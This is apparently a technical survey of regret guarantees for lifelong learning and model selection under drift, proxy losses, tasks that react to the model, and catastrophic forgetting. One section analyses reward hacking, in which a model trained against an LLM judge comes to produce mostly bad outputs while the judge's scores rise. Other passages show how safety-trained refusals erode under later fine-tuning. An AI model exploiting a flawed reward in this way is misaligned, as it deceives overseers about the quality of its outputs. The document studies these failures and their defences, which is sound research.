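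The constants weaken the bound further. With 95% confidence, one term of the bound is 0.38 for 100 independent tasks. If the tasks come in 20 groups of five, with dependence inside each group, that term is 1.21, which is more than the largest possible loss. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,500 independent tasks or 14,700 grouped ones. If every task depends on every other, as can happen when users respond to earlier versions of a model, w equals n and the term does not shrink as tasks are added.

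The second extension lets the environment change. Pentina and Lampert look for a good transfer algorithm, which uses data from the previous and current tasks to produce a predictor, rather than for one representation or starting point that suits all tasks. Each candidate algorithm must have the same expected loss at every point in the sequence, whatever happened before the two tasks it uses. Its past performance is then evidence about its future performance, and the uncertainty shrinks like 1/√(n − 1).

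Pentina and Lampert illustrate this with a two-dimensional classification problem in which the data rotate by 30 degrees from each task to the next. A transfer algorithm rotates the old data by some angle, adds the new data, and fits a linear classifier to both. They chose the angle by minimising their bound, using 2 to 11 tasks with ten examples each. The average error on the next task was 14.2%, compared with 15.0% without transfer and 13.5% with the correct angle, so the method achieved about half of the possible improvement.

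In this example, the tasks change according to a fixed rule. A company that has fine-tuned its model on a series of programming languages might find that one way of reusing old data works equally well each time. But if the next task is medical advice, the company has no reason to expect the same result, and the theorem requires the rule to hold for that task too.

### When no single representation suits all the tasks

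The regret bound still holds under the drift that invalidated Theorem 6.1's guarantee. Over all 200 tasks in the example, A and B each have an average loss of 0.35, and EWA-LL has 0.351. Its regret is below 0.001 per task, although the bound allows 0.042. Yet EWA-LL averages 0.46 on the second hundred tasks, where B would have averaged 0.2. The regret is small because the comparator must use one representation for all 200 tasks, which is a poor strategy here.

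Some theorems avoid this problem by assuming that a good common representation exists. *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations* assumes that a small number k of unknown features is enough for every task, and guarantees a chosen accuracy on all of them. For linear features of d-dimensional inputs and error at most ε, finding the features takes on the order of dk^1.5/ε examples, and each task adds on the order of k/ε. Learning a linear task separately takes on the order of d/ε examples. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, sharing features takes fewer examples in total after about 32 tasks. If the tasks don't share these features, the guarantee doesn't apply.

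*Meta-LinEXP3* shows in more detail how much related tasks help. Before each task, the algorithm combines the directions of earlier tasks' average losses to set its starting preferences among the k actions available in each round. When the distribution of the actions' features is known, regret on a task with m rounds is at most 2√(mAΓ). Here A is a constant of the problem, and Γ is the expected value of −ln q, where q is the probability the algorithm initially gives to the action that the best policy for the task would choose.

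With 40 actions and no useful information from earlier tasks, q is 1/40 and Γ is 3.7. If the starting preferences always gave the right action a probability of one half, Γ would be 0.69 and the bound would be less than half as large. Without such improvement, the bound adds the same amount for every task, so total regret can grow linearly with the number of tasks.

Linear growth means only that the learner incurs the full regret of learning each task, as it would without transfer. EWA-LL's total regret bound also grows linearly whenever the within-task term is constant, like the 0.1 per task in the earlier table. A misleading starting preference can do more harm, since Γ may then exceed ln k.

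For total regret to grow more slowly than the number of tasks, the starting preferences must become increasingly accurate. An error that shrinks like 1/ln s by task s is enough if near-ties between actions are also rare. *Meta-LinEXP3* contains machine-checked proofs of these results, but no proof that the two averaging rules in its experiments meet the accuracy condition.

In simulations with 20 tasks of 30 rounds each, the main rule reduced total regret by 22.1% when all tasks pointed in the same direction and by 5.1% when tasks were allowed to differ most. Even in the second setting, the tasks shared a reference direction, so the 5.1% reduction was not measured on unrelated tasks. On film ratings, with each of 200 users as a task, transfer reduced the gap to the best available film by about 15%.

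### The price of a changing comparator

A more demanding comparator can change its choice as the tasks change. Regret against such a comparator is called dynamic regret or, for expert-weighting methods, tracking or shifting regret (*Adaptivity and Non-stationarity*, 2021). Orabona notes that a guarantee against a changing comparator is strictly stronger than one against a fixed comparator, because the fixed comparator is a special case.

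The proof for EWA-LL extends to this case if each expert is a schedule that names a representation for every task. With two representations, 200 tasks and at most one switch, there are 400 schedules, so the transfer term is √(ln 400/400) = 0.122, compared with 0.042 for a fixed choice. In the drift example, the best schedule has an average loss of 0.2, so the new guarantee is 0.322, below the 0.351 that ordinary EWA-LL achieves.

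A comparator that can switch without limit is too strong. Suppose a fair coin decides the correct answer in each round. Any learner is wrong half the time on average, but a comparator that can change every round is always right, so regret grows by an average of half an error per round. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2021) states the general result that no algorithm can guarantee dynamic regret that grows more slowly than T.

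Useful bounds therefore depend on how much the comparator moves. For convex losses, the usual measure is the path length P, the sum of the distances between the comparator's successive choices. Martin Zinkevich's 2003 analysis of gradient descent gives a total regret bound of order (1 + P)√T. A later algorithm, Ader, improves this to √(T(1 + P)), the best possible rate, by running several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and combining them.

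Neither rate includes a penalty for changing the model, but a company pays to test and release each new version. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) adds a fixed penalty for every change, however small, and obtains a total of order T^(2/3)P^(1/3) or √T, whichever is larger. The table uses T = 10,000 and P = 25, sets all constants to 1 and ignores logarithms.

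| Comparator and algorithm | Total regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparator | 100 | 0.010 |
| Moving comparator, gradient descent | 2,600 | 0.260 |
| Moving comparator, Ader | 510 | 0.051 |
| Moving comparator, with a fee for each change | 1,357 | 0.136 |

If the best choice keeps moving at a steady rate, even Ader's regret per round stops falling. For example, if the best choice moves by 0.01 per round, P equals 0.01T and regret per round levels off at about 0.1.

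Khodak and colleagues apply the same idea to the starting point of gradient descent. Suppose the tasks' best parameters cluster tightly around one point for the first half of the tasks and around another, at distance 1, for the second half. Any fixed starting point is then typically about 0.5 away from them, which is the V in the earlier regret bound. A reference point that jumps once can reduce V to about 0.1, but it adds a term of roughly (1 + P)/(VT). For 1,000 tasks this term is 0.02, so allowing the jump is clearly worthwhile. But the tasks' losses must still be convex, and the paper's guarantee for a new task again assumes independent draws from one distribution.

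### A different loss for each task

So far the tasks have changed but the loss function has stayed the same. A developer might instead score a coding task by failed tests, a translation task by human ratings, and a safety task by the share of harmful requests the model answers. The proof of the regret theorem doesn't require comparing losses across tasks, so each task can have its own loss function, provided that every loss stays between 0 and C and the within-task bound holds for each.

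The average that the theorem bounds is harder to interpret, because it combines failed tests with harmful answers and so depends on the units of each. If the developer multiplies the safety loss by ten and raises C to match, one safety task counts as much in the weights as ten did before. The developer's choice of units therefore determines how much safety matters relative to everything else, and a small regret is not evidence that this choice was right.

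A more serious problem arises when the recorded loss differs from the one people care about. Call the recorded loss the proxy. Suppose that on every task the proxy is within ε of the intended loss, for every representation and every h, and for the within-task learner's own predictions. Then, taking averages over all tasks:

1. The learner's intended loss is at most its proxy loss plus ε.
2. Its proxy loss is at most the best proxy loss of any comparator plus the proxy regret.
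3. The best proxy loss is at most the best intended loss plus ε, since the comparator with the best intended loss has a proxy loss no more than ε higher.

Putting these together gives

intended regret ≤ proxy regret + 2ε.

With ε = 0.05, the proxy can add 0.1. For 16 representations, 100 tasks and 200 examples per task, the bound rises from 0.218 to 0.318. With 10,000 tasks of 20,000 examples each, it rises from 0.022 to 0.122, and most of it is due to the proxy. More tasks help the learner find what does best on the proxy, but they don't make the proxy more accurate.

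The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose A and B both have a proxy loss of 0.30, but their intended losses are 0.35 and 0.25. The proxy is off by only 0.05 for each option, yet a learner that always uses A has no proxy regret and an intended regret of 0.1. But an error that is the same for every option doesn't change the regret, because it cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. For example, a rater who marks every answer 0.05 too harshly still ranks the answers correctly.

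The condition must also hold for every option, not only on average. If fifteen of sixteen representations have a loss of 0.3 on both measures, and the last has a proxy loss of 0.1 and an intended loss of 0.9, the average error is only 0.05. But EWA-LL moves its weight to the last representation because its proxy loss is the lowest, and the intended regret approaches 0.6 as the number of tasks grows.

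### Learned rewards

The same thing can happen when a developer trains a language model against a learned reward. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study training against an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of human experts. They assume that training reaches the exact optimum of the usual objective, which rewards high scores and penalises distance from the starting model. The probability of an output x after training is then proportional to

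(its probability before training) × exp(λ S(x)),

where S(x) is the judge's score and λ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Regret is the shortfall, on this objective with the true reward R in place of S, compared with a model trained directly on R. Their first theorem is

regret ≤ (λ/2) × coverage factor × variance of (R − S).

The variance measures the judge's error on the outputs that experts check, and again ignores any constant error. The coverage factor measures how much more often any model trained on a mixture of S and R might produce some output than that output appears among the checked ones. If training makes a rare output common, this factor is very large, and even a small variance guarantees little.

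They show the danger with a model that has one good output and K bad ones. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one, but the judge gives 0 to the good output and +1 to every bad one. If the starting model produces a bad output one time in a thousand, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. After training with λ = 10, 96% of outputs are bad, and each bad output is 957 times as common as before.

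Labelling more outputs from the starting model helps little. Suppose K = 1,000 and a label corrects the judge only on the exact output that received it. By their theorem, even after 1.8 million such labels, there is a 95% probability that at least 21% of the trained model's outputs are bad. Envelope sampling instead favours outputs that a plausible correction of the judge could make common, and needs about 20,000 labels to correct every bad output with the same probability. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a real judge can generalise from a labelled output to similar ones.

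In experiments on clinical notes and on a sycophancy task, recalibrating the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking (high scores for poor outputs), while using labels on the starting model's outputs did not. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's score, an assumption that Dandapanthula and colleagues say typically cannot be verified.

Another approach is to be cautious where data are scarce. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy policy, which picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, with a pessimistic one, which also considers uncertainty about the reward. The greedy guarantee depends on how well the data cover every answer that some plausible reward function would rank first, while the pessimistic guarantee depends only on how well they cover the truly best answers. If the model that produced the data gives the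 best answer with probability 0.2 and some tempting wrong answer with probability 0.001, the relevant factor is 1,000 for the greedy policy and 5 for the pessimistic one. The pessimistic policy is harder to implement.

A proxy that closely resembles the true reward overall may still mislead. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the two rewards as vectors and offers a bound on the loss of true reward that improves as the angle θ between them shrinks. Its proof relies on the true reward rising by at least cos θ for every unit of distance the policy moves. This holds while the policy can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward, but it can fail at the edge of the set of possible policies.

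An example with three actions shows this. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1 and their proxy rewards are 1, 1.01 and −2, so the angle between the two reward vectors is about 30 degrees. A policy that starts with the first action will move to the second, because the proxy reward is slightly higher there. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, as the bound requires, this move loses 0.71 of true reward, but the bound allows a loss of only 0.19.

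Repeated training makes the problem worse if each run starts from the model the last run produced. In the exponential formula, five runs with λ = 2 and the same judge have the same effect as one run with λ = 10, if each run penalises distance only from the model it started with. In the example with one bad output per thousand, the share of bad outputs after each run is 0.7%, 5%, 29%, 75% and 96%, while the judge's average score rises every time. If every run instead penalises distance from the original model, the share stays at 0.7%.

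Fresh labels between runs also help. If experts check a hundred outputs, the chance that at least one is bad is 10% for the original model, 52% after the first run and over 99% after the second. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe this relabelling as the usual defence against reward hacking, though each round requires new annotations and another training run.

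## Theory for tasks that react to the model

All the comparators so far, including those that change over time, face the same tasks as the learner. This comparison is fair only if a different model would have met the same tasks. Suppose a company has 1,000 jobs in one code base and can use version A or version B of a coding agent for each job. Both versions complete the first job, but A leaves a sound database design and B leaves a faulty one that nobody can later replace. With the faulty design, every later job fails whichever version does it. A company that starts with B therefore has 999 failures, while one that uses A from the start has none. The first company's regret is still zero, because A would also have failed those 999 jobs after B's faulty design.

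### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Write Fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss in round t after the learner has made the choices x₁ to xₜ. Ordinary regret replaces only the current choice, while the policy regret of Arora and colleagues replaces the whole history:

ordinary regret = Σₜ Fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over a of Σₜ Fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a)

policy regret = Σₜ Fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over a of Σₜ Fₜ(a, …, a).

In the example, ordinary regret is 999 − 999 = 0 and policy regret is 999 − 0 = 999. The two definitions give the same value when the loss depends only on the current choice.

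Repeated retraining can settle on a model that has policy regret but no ordinary regret. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies predictors whose deployment changes the data later used to retrain them, including self-evolving language-model systems. A deployed model is stable when it is the best model for the data its own deployment produces, so further retraining leaves it unchanged. Suppose that deploying A produces data on which A has a loss of 0.5 and B has 0.6, while deploying B produces data on which B has a loss of 0.1. Then A is stable and has no ordinary regret, but its policy regret is 0.4 per round.

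*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that low policy regret does not guarantee low ordinary regret, even though it looks like the stricter standard. In its counterexample, a learner earns 1/2 for making the same choice three times running, 1 for switching after two equal choices, and nothing if its previous two choices differed. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that never switches earns about 500, which is as much as any strategy can earn. But the ordinary comparator earns about 1,000, because it is credited for switching in every round while the history stays unchanged. A learner that alternates between two choices earns almost nothing and has almost no ordinary regret, because no choice would have earned anything on that history. The paper also proves that the conflict disappears in two-player games if both sides use stable no-regret algorithms, meaning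 ones that react only slightly when a few of the other side's moves change.

### Where the extra loss comes from

Kim and colleagues apply policy regret to the selector mentioned earlier, which picks a prompt and a set of model parameters before each round. A round may be a coding job or a single question, and the selector chooses from a list of ready-made candidates. The comparator is the best single pair of prompt and parameters, used from the start. Write dₜ(a) for candidate a's loss in round t on its own history. The learner's loss minus the comparator's is then exactly the sum of three terms:

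- Selection regret is the total own-history loss of the candidates the selector chose, minus that of the best candidate it was allowed to choose.
- Family restriction is the gap between the best candidate it was allowed to choose and the best pair overall. It matters when, for example, the selector may change the prompt but not the parameters.
- The state effect is the loss that actually occurred minus the own-history loss of the candidates chosen.

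The state effect can be negative, because a candidate may inherit better work than it would have produced. In the database example, a company that uses B throughout has a selection regret of 999 and no state effect. If the company instead switches to A after the first job, its selection regret is zero and the state effect is 999. The failures are the same in both cases, but in the second the selector can't undo the damage even though it is now using the right version.

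Kim and colleagues use this kind of irreversible system to show in Proposition 5 that zero ordinary regret can coexist with policy regret of T − 1. Proposition 6 extends the problem to every possible selector. It uses two environments that look identical before the first choice, but starting with B does the damage in one and starting with A does it in the other. If a selector starts with B with probability p, its expected policy regret is p(T − 1) where B is harmful and (1 − p)(T − 1) where A is. At least one of these is (T − 1)/2 or more, which is 499.5 for 1,000 rounds. Learning afterwards which environment it is in doesn't help the selector. A useful guarantee therefore has to exclude environments where harm never fades.

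### A bound for influence that ends

Kim and colleagues assume bounded influence, meaning that the loss in each round depends only on the current choice and the previous m choices, with no indirect effect from older ones. If m differs between prompts and parameters and the selector can change both, the larger value applies. The rule that turns histories into losses must also be fixed before the selector makes its random draws.

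The selector gives every candidate a weight and multiplies it by exp(−ηdₜ(a)) after each round, as EWA-LL does with representations. It keeps its current candidate a with probability exp(−ηdₜ(a)) and otherwise draws again from the updated weights, because drawing a new candidate every round would constantly mix the histories.

Redrawing only some of the time doesn't change how likely the selector is to hold each candidate in any given round. Let qₜ be the weights before the update, scaled to sum to 1, and let Z be the average of exp(−ηdₜ) under qₜ. The probability that the selector had candidate a and kept it is qₜ(a) exp(−ηdₜ(a)), which equals Z qₜ₊₁(a). The probability that it drew again and landed on a is (1 − Z) qₜ₊₁(a). These sum to qₜ₊₁(a), the same probability that a fresh draw would give.

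Selection regret is thus at most (ln K)/η + ηT/8 for K candidates with equal starting weights, as in the earlier theorem. In any round the selector draws again with probability at most η, so it expects at most η(T − 1) new draws. Each one can affect the losses of at most m rounds, by at most 1 each. Adding the two parts and choosing the best η gives Theorem 2:

policy regret ≤ 2√(ln K · [T/8 + m(T − 1)]).

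With 24 candidates and 1,000 rounds, the total bound is 39.9 if earlier choices have no influence, which is the transfer term from the EWA-LL theorem multiplied by the number of rounds. If each choice also affects the next four rounds, the bound rises to 228.9. The selector then uses η = 0.028, and the expected number of new draws is at most 28, so mixed histories account for up to 111 of the total and learning for the other 118.

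The bound is useful only if m is small compared with the number of rounds. With 1,000 rounds and 24 candidates, the bound exceeds 1,000 once m reaches 79, so it no longer guarantees anything.

### What the developer has to observe

Theorem 2 also assumes that after every round the selector learns dₜ(a) for every candidate, including those it did not use (counterfactual feedback). For the coding agent, this would mean maintaining 24 copies of the code base, one for each candidate, and letting each copy develop as if the company had used that candidate from the start. Simulated users would have to respond to each copy separately. If the resulting estimates are off by up to 0.05 in every round, they can add 100 to the bound over 1,000 rounds, which is the same penalty of 2ε per round as for a proxy loss.

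Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that an environment that remembers only two earlier choices can force regret of order T^(2/3), even if the learner knows how every candidate would have done on the history that the learner created. The environment can do this by delaying the effect of each choice by one round. All candidates then show the same loss in the current round, and the learner finds out only how its previous choice did.

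The proof combines this with a penalty for each switch. The losses of two options follow the same random walk, except that one is always slightly higher, by 0.1 if there are 1,000 rounds. A learner that stays with one option sees only the walk and learns nothing about the other option. To find the better one, it has to switch on the order of 100 times and take the penalty each time. If it doesn't, it risks losing an extra 0.1 per round, which also adds up to about 100.

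Kim and colleagues give two guarantees that need less feedback than Theorem 2. One uses a single probe per round, which tests a randomly chosen candidate. The selector divides the result by the probability of choosing that candidate, which makes the estimate right on average. The evaluator must run independently of the deployed system and not affect it. Using one probe per round cuts the number of evaluations over 1,000 rounds from 24,000 to 1,000, but each probe must still run on the candidate's own history.

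The other guarantee uses a method from Arora and colleagues that needs only deployment outcomes. The selector keeps each choice for a block of b rounds and learns from the block's average loss. Only the losses in the first m rounds of a block can depend on choices made before it. Longer blocks reduce the share of rounds affected by earlier choices but give the selector fewer results to learn from, and the best block length gives total regret of order T^(2/3).

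The table shows the bounds for 24 candidates.

| Feedback after each round | Total bound, T = 1,000, m = 0 | Total bound, T = 1,000, m = 4 | Bound per round, T = 1,000,000, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate on its own history | 40 | 229 | 0.007 |
| One candidate on its own history | 391 | 451 | 0.014 |
| Deployment outcomes only | 391 | over 1,000 | 0.16 |

Companies ordinarily have only deployment outcomes as feedback. With this feedback, the guarantee gives no meaningful bound on regret after 1,000 rounds and only a weak one after a million. In general, no algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3) rate from such outcomes alone.

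Old logs are a poor substitute for running the candidates. With m = 4, a log contains a candidate's own-history loss only once the company has used that candidate five times in a row. If the company had picked among the 24 candidates at random each round, this would happen for a given candidate in about one round in eight million.

### Experiments on database queries

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas by having Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters, turn questions into database queries in SQL. They wrote six prompts and trained three LoRA adapters. Pairing each prompt with each adapter, and with the original weights alone, gave 24 combinations. They trained the adapters three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

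The evaluation set of Spider, the first benchmark, has 1,034 separate questions, so there is no state effect. The best fixed combination failed on 299.7 questions on average. A selector that could change only the prompt had a selection regret of 8.9 failures, compared with 15.4 for one that could use all 24 combinations. But the best prompt with the original weights had 51.3 more failures than the best combination, so the prompt-only selector had 60.2 extra failures, about four times as many as the selector that could use all 24.

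Part of the full list's advantage came from its size. When Kim and colleagues gave each selector only four candidates, changing parameters alone did about as well as changing both, with 19.7 extra failures for parameters alone and 20.9 for both. Learning during deployment didn't help in this test either. With all 24 combinations available, the selector averaged 315.0 failures, while keeping the combination that had done best on separate development data gave 309.3.

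Weaker feedback removed most of the benefit of learning. Extra failures on Spider rose from 15.4 with full feedback to 24.2 with single probes and 24.3 with only deployment outcomes. Picking one combination at random and never changing it gave 26.6 extra failures.

To study inherited state, Kim and colleagues used SParC, a benchmark of dialogues in which later questions build on earlier ones. The model could see the SQL it had written earlier in the same dialogue, which it may have written under a different prompt or adapter. The evaluation had 1,203 turns in 422 dialogues. Each dialogue began with an empty history and had at most five turns, so a choice could affect at most four later turns.

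| Result on SParC | Fresh draw every turn | Lazy selector |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 1,145 | 12 |
| Selection regret | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| State effect | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| Total failures | 489.8 | 492.2 |

The lazy selector switched about a hundredth as often and did slightly worse, although the difference of 2.4 failures had a standard error of 1.6. Some inherited queries helped the model and others misled it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The lazy selector's policy regret was about 26.5, compared with the upper bound of 251 that Theorem 2 gives for this many turns.

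Simulations show what happens when they don't cancel. With four candidates, 4,096 rounds and a penalty of 0.2 whenever recent prompts were mixed, fresh draws led to an excess loss of 590, compared with 149 for the lazy selector, even though selection regret was 145 for both. When Kim and colleagues turned the penalty into a reward of the same size, fresh draws did better by 441. Switching less often protects against the worst case, but a developer can't assume that it improves results.

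### Selection is not training

As with EWA-LL, all the candidate versions in this theory exist before the first round. The selector chooses among them, and the theorems don't cover the training that produces them.

If the choices were training decisions instead, sequential fine-tuning would violate bounded influence directly, because the weights after the tenth run still depend on the first run. Starting each run from the base model removes this dependence, but earlier versions can still influence the new model through the data they helped produce.

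Some theorems don't require the influence of past choices to stop completely. *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory* (Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg, 2022) lets every past choice affect the present, as long as the influence fades fast enough. Its memory capacity H is the sum, over all k, of k times the influence that remains after k rounds. Policy regret over T rounds is of order √(HT), which is the best possible rate in the worst case. H is 90 if influence shrinks by 10% per round and 9,900 if it shrinks by 1%. If influence doesn't shrink, H is infinite and the guarantee disappears. The theorem also requires that the losses be convex and that the learner know how past choices affect the current state. Neither condition holds when a large network is trained on its users' reactions.

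*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the environment have unlimited memory if its total reaction over T rounds stays within a budget of order √T. With the constant set to 1, the budget for 1,000 rounds is about 32, so the environment can hardly react to what it remembers. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends policy regret to opponents in games with hidden information, but assumes that they respond only to a fixed number of recent policies.

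### Which deployments meet the condition

Bounded influence is most plausible when each request stands alone, as when a model translates documents or sorts invoices for a client who would send the same ones whatever the model did. It is also plausible for a chat service that deletes its history after each conversation, if one conversation does not affect what the user asks in the next. Then m is at most the length of a conversation, as in SParC. This bound does not hold for an assistant that stores memories about its users.

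Code bases are a much harder case. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines added to 215 open-source repositories for at least five months. Code from agents working under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unmodified for longer than human code. They found no reliable difference between human code and code from Devin, a fully autonomous agent. Code that stays in place can affect every later job that uses it, although its survival alone doesn't show that it makes those jobs harder.

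Two benchmarks suggest that inherited code often causes trouble. In *EvoCode-Bench*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 13 coding agents chains of 5 to 15 requests in a persistent workspace. Most scored 22 to 40 points higher when they started each request from a correct reference solution than when they continued their own work. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 78.9 from the reference solutions and 44.0 from its own work. The gap overstates the effect of inherited code, because an attempt that failed once scored zero on all later requests in its chain. The score of 78.9 is also the wrong comparator for policy regret, which would make every candidate continue from its own code.

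In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and code quality declined as they went on. Better prompts reduced one measure of poor structure by up to 62% at the start but did not stop the decline. Policy regret could still be small, since the best fixed candidate's code would also get worse.

Training on users' conversations may break the condition even when the developer deletes old data. Suppose a company trains each month's model only on the previous month's conversations. Those conversations reflect the habits of the previous model, which learned from conversations with the one before it. A habit can therefore pass from model to model long after the company has deleted the conversations where it first appeared. Its influence fades only if each round of training weakens it.

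## Theory of what happens to earlier tasks

The compound regret of Alquier and colleagues counts the loss on a task only while that task is running. If the model after task 9 gets every example from task 3 wrong, the regret is the same as if it got them all right.

This matters little in the theorem's setting, because the user can save the representation and the h from task 3 and go back to them. But a general assistant has only its latest weights, and its safety training is in effect an early task. The model learns to refuse harmful requests and is later trained on code or medicine, but people keep sending harmful requests. It has to keep refusing them after this unrelated training, and in fine-tuning experiments it often fails to.

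### Two requests and two weights

A model with two weights shows how the loss on an earlier task comes back. It computes a refusal score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two features of a request, where 1 means refuse and 0 means answer. Its loss is the squared error. Task A is one harmful request with features (1, 0) and correct score 1. Task B is one harmless request with features (0.6, 0.8) and correct score 0. The requests share the first feature, as questions about poisoning someone and storing pesticide might. The weights (1, −0.75) give the correct score for both.

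Training starts with the weights at (0, 0) and runs gradient descent on one task at a time until that task's loss is zero. Each step moves the weights along the features of the current request, so a run ends at the weights nearest its starting point that fit that request.

| Run | Loss on its task before the run | Weights after the run | Loss on A after | Loss on B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: task A | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.360 |
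| 2: task B | 0.360 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.130 | 0 |
| 3: task A | 0.130 | (1, −0.48) | 0 | 0.047 |
| 4: task B | 0.047 | (0.87, −0.65) | 0.017 | 0 |

Every run ends with zero loss on its own task, but after run 2 the score for the harmful request has dropped from 1 to 0.64. A developer who watches only the current task's loss would not notice. Training on task A again restores the score, and the next run on B lowers it again, by less each time.

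### Forgetting and regret

Write Lₜ(w) for the loss of weights w on task t, and wₜ for the weights after training on task t. For T tasks,

regret = (1/T) Σₜ Lₜ(wₜ₋₁) − min over u of (1/T) Σₜ Lₜ(u)

forgetting = (1/T) Σₜ [Lₜ(w_T) − Lₜ(wₜ)].

This regret measures the model's loss on each task just before training on it, while the compound regret averages the loss over the whole task. Forgetting measures the loss of the final weights w_T on old tasks, which neither regret does. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) compares this regret with forgetting for linear models that reach zero loss on each task in turn. The paper assumes that a single setting w* solves every task, so the comparator's loss is zero. After two runs in the table, regret is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68 and forgetting is (0.13 + 0)/2 = 0.065.

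Neither forgetting nor regret bounds the other. For example, a model can have high regret with zero forgetting if it faces 100 tasks that each use a separate feature and have a correct score of 1. The model starts each task with a loss of 1, learns the correct weight, and never changes that weight again. It forgets nothing, but its regret is 1 per task.

The opposite case, low regret with high forgetting, is worse for safety. One example has 1,000 tasks with one request each. The first 900 have features (1, 0) and a correct score of 0, which the starting weights (0, 0) already give. In each of the last 100 tasks, the features turn another 0.9 degrees towards (0, 1), and the correct score equals the second feature. The weights (0, 1) would solve all 1,000 tasks. The loss on each task before its training run is below 0.00025, and total regret is 0.024. But the final weights are about (0.99,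 1), which give the first request a score of 0.99 instead of 0, and forgetting is 0.93. No single run raises the loss on the first request by more than 0.016.

Evron and colleagues prove that such sequences can bring forgetting arbitrarily close to 1, its maximum in their setting. In their construction, neighbouring tasks are also similar, which keeps the model far from w*, and most tasks are nearly at right angles to the last one.

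Regret stays low in their setting whatever the order of the tasks. The weights that fit task t form a flat set that contains w*, and training moves to the nearest point of that set. If the inputs have length at most 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives

Lₜ(wₜ₋₁) ≤ ‖wₜ₋₁ − w*‖² − ‖wₜ − w*‖².

When training starts from zero, the right-hand side summed over all tasks is at most ‖w*‖², so total regret is too. If the runs on A and B alternate forever, the losses before each run (1, 0.36, 0.13, 0.047 and so on) add up to 1.5625, the squared length of (1, −0.75). A model could therefore forget almost everything it learned early on even though its regret bound doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

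### When forgetting fades

Evron and colleagues show that when a model trains on two tasks once each, forgetting is zero for every possible set of answers only if the inputs of the two tasks overlap completely or not at all (every angle between them is 0 or 90 degrees). If w* has length 1, the worst angle is 45 degrees, where forgetting can reach 0.125. After ten rounds of both tasks, the worst angle is about 13 degrees and forgetting is at most 0.0094. Nearly identical tasks interfere little at first, but the model takes a long time to settle on weights that suit both.

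For longer sequences, the order of the tasks matters most. If T tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, forgetting after k runs is at most T²/√k. With ten tasks, this bound takes a million runs to fall to 0.1. Random order is much better, and *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) proves that it works even if no task ever repeats, with a bound that shrinks as one over the fourth root of the number of tasks. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) cites a faster rate of 1/√k for random order.

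Tsipory and colleagues study a greedy rule that many developers would find natural: train next on whichever task the model currently does worst. On random data and on image classification with CIFAR-100, their greedy orderings reduced the average loss faster than random order. In the worst case, however, a single greedy pass can leave a loss that doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows. If tasks may repeat, the bound for greedy order becomes 1/∛k.

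A developer can also penalise moving the weights away from where the previous run ended. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) adds (λ/2)‖w − wₜ₋₁‖² to half the squared error in each run. With λ = 1 in the two-request example, run 2 would end at (0.82, −0.24). The loss on A would be 0.032 instead of 0.130, but the loss on B would be 0.09 instead of zero.

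Levinstein and colleagues prove that when tasks come in random order, a penalty that grows from run to run reduces the expected average loss to at most 20/(k + 1), if w* and the inputs have length at most 1. This rate is the best possible, and the bound falls to 0.1 after about 200 runs. For 100 runs, their schedule raises λ from 4.3 to 219. On a task with one example of length 1, the first run removes 19% of the error and the last removes 0.5%. The model has almost stopped learning by the end. This is acceptable only because the last task in a random order matters no more than any other, whereas a company that trains a new skill last wants the model to learn it.

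The penalty needs only the previous weights, while cycling through the tasks requires access to all the old data. For random order, the developer must have every task in advance and shuffle them, or the tasks must happen to arrive in random order. Safety training followed by a series of product updates meets neither condition.

All of these results also assume that one setting of the weights solves every task. If later data contain answers to requests that are refused in the safety data, no such setting exists and the bounds don't apply. The argument for applying linear results to neural networks covers only very wide networks whose training is nearly linear.

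### What a learner has to remember

After run 1, the model could have learned task B without forgetting task A by changing only w₂, from 0 to −0.75. To make only that change, the training algorithm needs information that the weights (1, 0) alone don't contain, namely that task A fixed w₁ and left w₂ free.

In a linear model with d weights, a matrix of about d² numbers can record which directions earlier tasks have fixed. Levinstein and colleagues note that a penalty based on this matrix guarantees zero loss on all past tasks without storing the raw data. The matrix would have about 9.6 billion entries for the LoRA correction, which has about 98,000 trainable numbers, and about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries for all the weights of a nine-billion-parameter model. Practical methods therefore usually keep only the diagonal, which loses the guarantee.

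Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, extend the point to any kind of model. They choose a pass-or-fail test for each task, such as a maximum error, and call an algorithm optimal if, after training on each task, its weights pass the tests for all tasks so far. Each task has a set of weights that pass its test, so the algorithm must find weights in the intersection of these sets.

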